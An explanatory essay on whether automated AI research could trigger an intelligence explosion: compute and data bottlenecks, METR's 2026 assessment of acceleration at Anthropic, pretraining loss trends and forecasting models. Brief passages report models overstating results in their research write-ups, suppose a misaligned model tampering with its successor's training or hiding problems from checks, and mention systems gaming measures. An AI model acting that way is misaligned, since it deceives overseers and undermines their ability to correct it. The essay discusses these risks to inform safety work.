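The most important dispute is over whether the scarce input is chips or the experiments run on them. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If experiments are what matter, both inputs then grow together and the limit on progress disappears. Sceptics answer that the experiments that count are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that better algorithms don't allow more of these, because the largest runs grow to use all the efficiency available. Davidson replies that, by this argument, algorithmic progress should already have slowed down. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments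 those chips can run has fallen over the past ten years, but algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

### Four laboratories and two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in AI research itself. Their data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024.

The method uses the fact that wages rose over those years while compute became much cheaper. If compute can easily replace researchers, firms should have bought much more compute per employee. If the two are useless without each other, that ratio should have barely changed. In the model, σ is the percentage change in compute per employee for each 1% change in wages relative to the price of compute.

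Their first version measures compute in raw operations and finds an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. Their second version measures compute in near-frontier experiments and finds σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing. Both versions use the same data, but the price of an operation fell relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because each experiment needed more and more compute.

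These are close to the most hopeful and the most sceptical answers possible, and they rest on only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the answer, and it did. The experiments version has a more worrying flaw. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they took a report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that fraction to every firm and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, when they were trying to measure the effect of changes in that number.

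With so little evidence, people who model the intelligence explosion have had to choose an assumption about experiment compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that it alone drives algorithmic progress, so a million automated researchers would add nothing without more chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiment compute out of its equations and recommends it for future research.

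### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Davidson's point about the past ten years looks weaker given some later work on where algorithmic progress came from. The question is whether an improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every model size or by a larger factor in larger models.

In a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers, the design nearly all language models now use, and small LSTMs, an older design. According to an Epoch AI newsletter, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Most of the remaining algorithmic progress came from a change in how developers balance model size against the amount of data, which also matters more in bigger runs. Other innovations contributed little.

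Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that, by Gundlach's estimates, training efficiency improved about 21,000-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. If nobody had trained a model with more than 10^18 operations, the improvement would have been 155-fold, doubling every thirteen months, and nearly all of it would have come from the Transformer.

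So the absence of a slowdown may be weaker evidence than Davidson thought. If measured progress came mostly from using a couple of old inventions in bigger models, the discovery of new ones could have slowed without anyone noticing. Some evidence also supports the sceptics directly. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago group reviewed the literature and found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

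However, Gundlach's own experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the estimates for frontier models extrapolate from them by five orders of magnitude. The estimates also cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Nobody has a comparable measurement for the later stage, in which models learn to reason by attempting problems with checkable answers, although that stage has produced much of the recent progress.

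Davidson acknowledges this point in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026). He writes that if algorithmic progress would be half as fast with training compute held constant, the estimate of *r* should also be halved, and that this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Halving Ho and Whitfill's uncorrected range of 1.2 to 1.9 gives 0.6 to 0.95, which is entirely below 1.

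Two considerations point the other way. First, some of the estimates of *r* for language models assume that software efficiency triples each year. Epoch AI's best guess is now closer to tenfold, which would roughly double those estimates. Second, an explosion might begin at a scale where nobody has looked for algorithms yet. Forethought's note on scale suggests that larger training runs make new algorithms possible. An explosion that starts after training runs have reached 10^32 operations might yield many algorithms that don't work at 10^27. If so, waiting for more chips would make an eventual explosion more likely, which makes a late arrival less reassuring.

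The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since their estimates overlap. Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that software progress would raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. The Epoch AI author, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, gives about a 15% chance of software progress that large in a year.

### Data and teamwork

Even with enough compute, AI systems need something to learn from to keep improving. Today's models learn from human writing, demonstrations by paid experts, and practice problems that people have constructed. Once AI systems are better at research than humans, people can't supply examples of better research.

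Davidson takes this objection seriously and identifies two problems. Developers can currently improve their data by drawing on what experts already know, but to go beyond the best experts they would have to create new knowledge. Davidson calls the second problem a "paradigm tax". A model can learn about the Transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. A technique that an AI invented last week has no such literature, and today's models learn poorly from a handful of examples. The AI might therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on methods it invents.

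But Davidson argues that these data problems would slow the explosion without stopping its acceleration. If going beyond human data makes every step take 50% longer, steps that would have taken 100, 71 and 50 days take 150, 107 and 75, and each is still shorter than the one before. Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the whole process more than twice as long. The argument depends on the slowdown staying roughly constant. If good data became harder to create with every generation, the slowdown would grow and could cancel the acceleration. Davidson expects otherwise because AI can create hard problems and check the answers more easily than it can solve them. Games are the clearest example. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training through play, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer.

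Unlike medicine or politics, research on algorithms resembles a game in some respects, because an AI can run a test and see whether a new method is faster. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore separate narrow from broad capabilities. In their model, AI could improve much faster at optimising its own training than at other work. They also let the strength of this feedback loop vary, so an acceleration can start and then hit a bottleneck. They roughly calculate that each additional point on an index of AI capability must raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. The figure since coding agents arrived was about 9% and had been increasing.

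In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell describes a limit that the standard formula omits. The formula assumes that a big enough team can make progress arbitrarily fast, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million researchers need a way to avoid duplicating work. Trammell argues that the outcome depends on how fast the tools for dividing up work improve. If they keep pace with the number of researchers, the standard results hold. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if they improve more slowly still, progress settles at a higher but steady rate. Nobody has measured which of these applies. Automated researchers have an advantage, since a new copy can begin with everything its predecessor knew.

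### How large the speed-up might be

Davidson and Tom Houlden built the main uncertainties into a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It starts when a developer can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, and the stock of chips stays fixed from then on. The simulation gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that ten years do. For the same progress within four months, the chances are about 40% and 10%.

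For a sense of scale, it took three years to get from GPT-2, which could write a passable paragraph, to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get to o3, a reasoning model from 2025.

The answers depend on three main guesses:

- Automation makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster at the outset, with a median of 8.
- *r* then lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and declines as software approaches its limits.
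- Those limits are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away in training efficiency.

The median value of *r* depends on a lot of judgement. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4, an estimate for computer vision. They double it because better training makes AI smarter as well as cheaper, and raise it again, to 4, for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it because experiment compute doesn't grow, some algorithms only work at new scales of hardware, and returns get worse over time. The reduction for hardware scale, from 3 to 1.7, is about as large as Gundlach's results imply, so the simulation already makes some allowance for that problem.

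The limits are even less certain. Part of the estimate applies Chinchilla scaling, a rule about the best ratio of data to model size, to the human brain. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson's colleague James Tillman doubts this step because it implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

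The simulation also sets σ at 1, which puts no ceiling on the pace. The sceptics reject this assumption. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to growing compute, so with compute frozen, software would have to improve six times as fast as before, on average, to make three years of progress in one. The median initial speed-up is eightfold, so this can happen even if *r* is a little below 1 and the pace declines from the start. Ten years of progress in one requires a twentyfold average, so the dispute over *r* matters much more for that result.

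The same method converts the ceilings in the table into rates of total progress. If labour increases a thousandfold and the stock of chips keeps growing as it has, total progress runs at about 1.5 times today's pace with ρ at −1, about 3 times at −0.4 (the figure for American manufacturing), and nearly 6 times at −0.2. These initial speeds would fall as ideas became harder to find. Still, the compute bottleneck would keep the initial speed-up below threefold only if AI research depended more on its equipment than American manufacturing does.

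### The time available to align each generation

Suppose a developer now produces a markedly more capable model every six months. At 1.5 times the current pace, the interval would shrink to four months. At 3 times it would be about nine weeks, and at 6 times a little over four weeks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* considers a faster case, in which *r* stays at Ho and Whitfill's estimates and nothing else slows progress. The pace then increases tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's speed takes five weeks and the interval between models falls to less than three weeks.

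In that interval, someone has to find out whether the new model does what its developers intend, fix what is wrong, and check that the fix hasn't merely taught it to hide the problem. Automated researchers could do much of this work quickly, but alignment research also needs scarce chips for experiments on the newest models. If compute is the bottleneck, researchers could develop ideas faster than they could test them. That would favour alignment methods that can be justified by argument or tried out on small models, though tests on small models would miss any behaviour that appears only in large ones.

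Long training runs might slow progress somewhat. They can currently take three months or more, so a developer that had to train every generation from scratch couldn't produce a new one every three weeks. But it could keep improving an existing model through further training, or use its efficiency gains to shorten the runs. Davidson and Houlden included retraining in one version of their simulation, and their main conclusions still held.

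They also assumed that nobody pauses to understand the latest system or make sure it is safe. The faster research moves, the larger the share of progress lost to such a pause. If a thorough check takes eight weeks and each generation takes six months to develop, the check slows progress by about a quarter. If a generation takes four and a half weeks, the same check slows progress by almost two-thirds, which a developer with a close rival will find much harder to accept. The alternative is to let an unchecked model help design its successor. A misaligned model could then tamper with the successor's training, and the people who might have noticed would by then be doing little of the research themselves.

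## What measurements from 2026 show about the speed of AI research

In the autumn of 2026, outside researchers from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, looked in detail at whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the leading developer that makes the Claude models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was the main reason. Other measurements from 2026 suggest no speed-up or a much bigger one, and some of them measure something other than speed.

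### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5, after work that ran from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

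METR's access included scores for models that Anthropic had never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could put released and unreleased models on one timeline. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

METR compared models of different ages using AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

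The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions, for example about how task difficulty is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

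Most of the team settled on "about twice" for tasks with a clear specification, and said 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Besides the index, they relied on other evidence, including internal evidence they could not publish.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. The 80% is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions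 to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

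METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

These restrictions weaken the argument for waiting, which depends on people noticing trouble in time. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. A government that had decided to act at a factor of two would have learned little from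 the public version.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its own models, sets a threshold at about that point. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as a case where the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

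Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. However, METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slow for Anthropic, while the policy's threshold is twice the fastest earlier rate. A twofold speed-up on METR's measure could therefore be somewhat less than twofold on the policy's.

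METR's view of the risk changed during the year. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very low, but thought Anthropic had argued this poorly, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

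### Other explanations for the same trend

A doubling on Anthropic's index need not come from AI doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, responds to METR by looking at each developer separately. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through problems at length. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed a similar speedup only in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic had made the same jump a year later. The frontier is not moving at four times its original rate, as it should be if AI assistance had added a second doubling on top of the first.

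This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, and it might help explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. But it conflicts with METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026. Outsiders can't resolve this conflict because the material Anthropic removed includes the evidence for METR's guess.

Another possibility is that progress jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, using only public models, one can argue for a single jump with no lasting change in the rate. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. A forum user replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope also rises to 1.63 times its earlier value. That is still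 a substantial acceleration, but smaller than the headline figure.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra estimates that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, the company's researchers must be getting about ten times as much work done.

She begins by measuring overall progress as growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. When two quantities multiply, their exponential growth rates add. Suppose algorithms used to supply a share *s* of the growth and training compute supplied the rest. If total growth doubles while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the increase:

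new algorithmic growth / old algorithmic growth = (*s* + 1) / *s* = 1 + 1/*s*

Algorithms must now improve 3 times as fast as before if they previously supplied half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

The next step is from algorithms to labour. Cotra assumes that research effort depends equally on labour and experiment compute. This is the case σ = 1 of the constant-elasticity formula, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

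research effort = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speedup. This calculation gives labour and compute equal weights, which is a simplification. If labour accounts for only a third of research input, as Ho and Whitfill guess, the requirement is the cube of the speedup, or 8 to 27 times as much labour. The constant-elasticity formula, with equal weights and the elasticity of substitution for American manufacturing, gives 5 to 22 times as much.

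Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate. AI therefore has to contribute more every month to hold progress at twice the old rate. Cotra estimates that the necessary increase after several months is perhaps 10 times, but warns that it could be much more or less.

In this calculation, ten times the labour means that each researcher does ten days' worth of work in a day, including the reading and thinking. This differs from having ten times as many people, who would get in one another's way.

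The calculation depends heavily on its starting point. Here is how the first two steps come out for other values in METR's range, if algorithms used to supply between half and two-thirds of progress and are responsible for the whole acceleration:

| Overall progress, compared with before | Algorithmic progress needed | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45–1.6 times | 2.1–2.6 times |
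| 1.4 times | 1.6–1.8 times | 2.6–3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5–3 times | 6.3–9 times |
| 3 times | 4–5 times | 16–25 times |

METR got a figure of 1.4 times when it included all developers. To reach that figure, AI would need to have roughly tripled research labour, which would be impressive, but much less so than a tenfold increase.

Cotra finds some support in staff reports. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Its earlier research had found that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, and the employees voted by adding emoji to a Slack message. Someone who finishes an afternoon's programming in twenty minutes may also have to wait a week for the experiment to run. The agreement between 10 and 12 could easily be a coincidence.

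### Google DeepMind's steady line

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment by the organisation.

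In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

These statements can be reconciled. If each improvement takes more work than the last, AI could be doing a growing share of the research while only keeping the pace steady, when it would otherwise have fallen. A steady index is therefore compatible with a large contribution from AI, but it does show that a company can hand most of its programming to AI without getting the doubling that METR found at Anthropic.

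### A sevenfold change in pretraining

The most dramatic figure of the year comes from OpenAI and concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the standard measure, called log-perplexity or simply loss. It is the average, over all tokens in a text the model has not seen, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss means better prediction.

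On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models on a set of its own code that it had kept out of training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to about 50%.

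*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss record, which covers 13 models, without using the figure for an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

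That doesn't mean research at OpenAI is going seven times as fast. A forum user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the obvious explanation is a backlog. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model in the spring as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company would then have had plenty of unused compute for several larger runs in quick succession. The longer-term average gives this explanation some support. Since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 averages 0.04 to 0.05 a year, only about twice the earlier slope. If the backlog explanation is right, the decline should soon slow.

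There are doubts about the measurement too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. OpenAI also admits that the test set is small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Even an accurate loss figure leaves out a lot about a model's capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a gap due mostly to reinforcement learning after pretraining. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the 2026 break in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in two broad capability indices,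 and that METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from producing more tokens.

Pachocki published the record partly to propose an agreement in which each developer would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied by releasing his company's own curve. He welcomed shared measures but listed drawbacks, including that a limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, which has its own alignment problems.

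### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Two tests from October measured the models' research ability directly. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the result. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each problem among 24 recruited experts, and the efficiency of the best models had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

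This matters for the argument that scarce chips will hold AI research back, because reaching the same finding with less than half the compute helps as much as doubling the number of chips. If the trend continued for a year, efficiency would rise another sixteenfold, though nobody knows how much compute good choices can save before the experiments themselves set the limit. The eight problems are also a small sample of what researchers do.

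Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether two models could find an improvement in training as good as a recent human-invented one they had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are only weak evidence about models' ability to invent.

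The models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which may matter more for alignment than their low scores. A laboratory that relies on thousands of automated researchers needs honest reports from them, because nobody will have time to repeat every experiment.

Such tests are getting harder to build. A good one needs a discovery that is important, easy to score and unknown to the model, and the test loses much of its value once newer models have been trained on text about that discovery. METR's evaluators have a similar difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research have become harder to measure as they improve. For now, the evidence suggests that AI systems doing research are very good at choosing experiments and much worse at inventing new methods.

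### Whether the acceleration will feed on itself

How much AI speeds up research depends heavily on whether it doubles the pace once or repeatedly. Cotra thinks that compounding is a reasonable default, and that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. That is much sooner than in most outside forecasts, including AI 2027. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic removed the details of its analysis of bottlenecks.

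In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Naam (2026) argues against expecting one. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects extraordinarily rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. But he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He says that each step forward takes exponentially more resources, that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current pace.

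In a weak feedback loop, each gain in AI leads, through better research, to a smaller further gain. If each further gain is a fifth as large as the last, an initial gain of 100 leads to 20 more, then 4, then 0.8, and the total comes to 125. If each is a tenth as large, the total is about 111. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, 9% against the 15% needed, imply a ratio of 0.6 and a total of 250. Their estimate of the loop's strength is three to six times the others, but on all of these estimates the loop is still too weak to produce runaway growth.

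Part of Naam's case, published in September, was that no runaway acceleration was visible. METR's report, published six weeks later, weakens any claim that AI research isn't speeding up, at least for Anthropic. It doesn't refute his estimate of the loop's strength, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still raise the pace. Naam and Cotra agree that AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain a given rate of progress. Cotra takes the higher rate at Anthropic as a sign that AI's contribution is already very large and growing, while Naam expects the growth to run out because the required contribution keeps rising.

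In his November replies to critics, Patel addresses the complaint that AI is nowhere near this useful in ordinary jobs. He agrees that current systems are worse than people at almost everything. But he thinks AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a computer can check, so AI could become very good at research while remaining mediocre elsewhere. The improved methods would then make AI better at everything else. He expects this to produce as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

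One critic replied that most of the difficulty lies in choosing what to measure, since a system that pursues a badly chosen measure will learn to game it. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as pretraining loss. Others might be how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that methods invented for a narrow purpose often turn out to be general. Researchers developed the Transformer for translation, and it now generates images.

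Patel also commissioned a study of why pretraining improved between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. The main improvements in public data sets were better filtering and better synthetic text. Both are work for AI researchers, so an automated AI researcher could in principle do both. The finding therefore supports the sceptics less than it would if the better data had come mainly from experts such as doctors or lawyers. The study covers only pretraining, so it doesn't show that an automated researcher could make the main data improvements in reinforcement learning, where the choice of tasks matters a great deal.

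Good measures haven't been enough so far, since models fell far short of the clear numerical target in Epoch AI's test. Patel's argument is mainly a reason to expect further training to close the gap, because developers can reward a model for hitting such targets.

There is good evidence that Anthropic's research sped up during the year to October 2026. The best available estimate is that work on well-defined tasks became twice as fast, though the factor could be anywhere from slightly above one to three. AI plausibly caused most of the speedup, but outsiders have to trust METR on this. Google DeepMind's steady index is a reason not to assume that every developer has accelerated as much.

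None of these data show that the acceleration is compounding. Anthropic's scores look roughly like a straight line that became steeper in late 2025, whereas compounding would make the line keep curving upwards. On the trend that dprkay read off METR's graph, AECI is rising by about 29 points a year. Another 29 points by the autumn of 2027 would suggest that Naam is right, and a gain of 60 or more would suggest that Cotra is. But on Cotra's extrapolation, superintelligence would exist by then, so a developer or government that waited for this evidence before funding alignment research would get the evidence too late to use it.

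## Forecasting models and what they assume about compute and deployment

Cotra and Naam disagree about how one curve will bend over the next year. Longer forecasts need a more elaborate model. The forecaster starts from the supply of chips, money and research effort, calculates what AI will be able to do with them, and uses the result to estimate a date. Any argument about alignment that uses such a date depends on how the forecaster expects computing power to grow, and on whether the forecast assumes that people put AI to use as soon as it works.

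### Biological anchors

Cotra's first forecast, a 2020 report on "biological anchors", was the best known of the early 2020s. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and how fast the available computation was growing. From these she calculated when somebody would have enough computation to train it.

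Cotra based the guesses about how much computation training would require on biological anchors. One was the computation that a human brain performs, and a much larger one was the computation performed by all animal brains in evolutionary history. Cotra then took a weighted average of the anchors. As Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* explains, most of the result came from the "neural net anchors", which start from the computation needed to train an artificial network about as powerful as a brain. That amount depends on the length of the practice exercises. If exercises lasting seconds are enough, training takes fairly little computation, but if the network has to practise on projects lasting months, each exercise takes far more.

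Cotra estimated the supply of training computation by multiplying spending on training by the computation a dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms. The model forecasts when training becomes affordable but does not cover deployment, including who would use the trained system.

The median date in Bio Anchors was about 2050, as Cotra (2022) recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. That now looks about twenty years too late, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error mostly to underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, and they became three times as efficient. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute grew about 10.7-fold, compared with the 3.6-fold her inputs had implied.

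A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. Suppose that transformative AI needs 10^35 with the same algorithms, which is twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more. Effective compute would reach that level in about 2042 if it grew 3.6-fold a year (0.56 orders of magnitude), and in about 2032 if it grew 10.7-fold a year (1.03 orders of magnitude). A tenfold error in the requirement would move the date by less than two years at the slower rate and by about one year at the faster. The growth rate had far more influence on the forecast than the strange anchors, which critics discussed at length.

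Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because nobody could optimise for it directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious gains, and matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy problem. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed the weakness at the time, and Marius Hobbhahn criticised the model for using fixed values for its main rates instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to transformative AI arriving as early as today's typical forecast.

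By 2022 Cotra had moved her forecast for transformative AI to a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She did so partly because progress had been surprisingly fast and partly because she had lowered her threshold for what such AI must be able to do. In 2020 she had imagined that it would have to do almost everything remote workers can do, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could then develop the rest. For example, if building an AI scientist would take humans ten years and AI speeds up that work tenfold, it would take one year.

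This revision changed both the event being forecast and its date. A system that does most of AI research can have its effect inside one company, before any customer has used it. Cotra has kept moving in the same direction and now regards superintelligence within a year as the naive extrapolation.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra's 2020 model did not include AI speeding up its own development. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) kept Cotra's probability distribution for the compute required for training and added this effect.

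Davidson measured the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run the AI. The 20% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it corresponds to about $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to labour.

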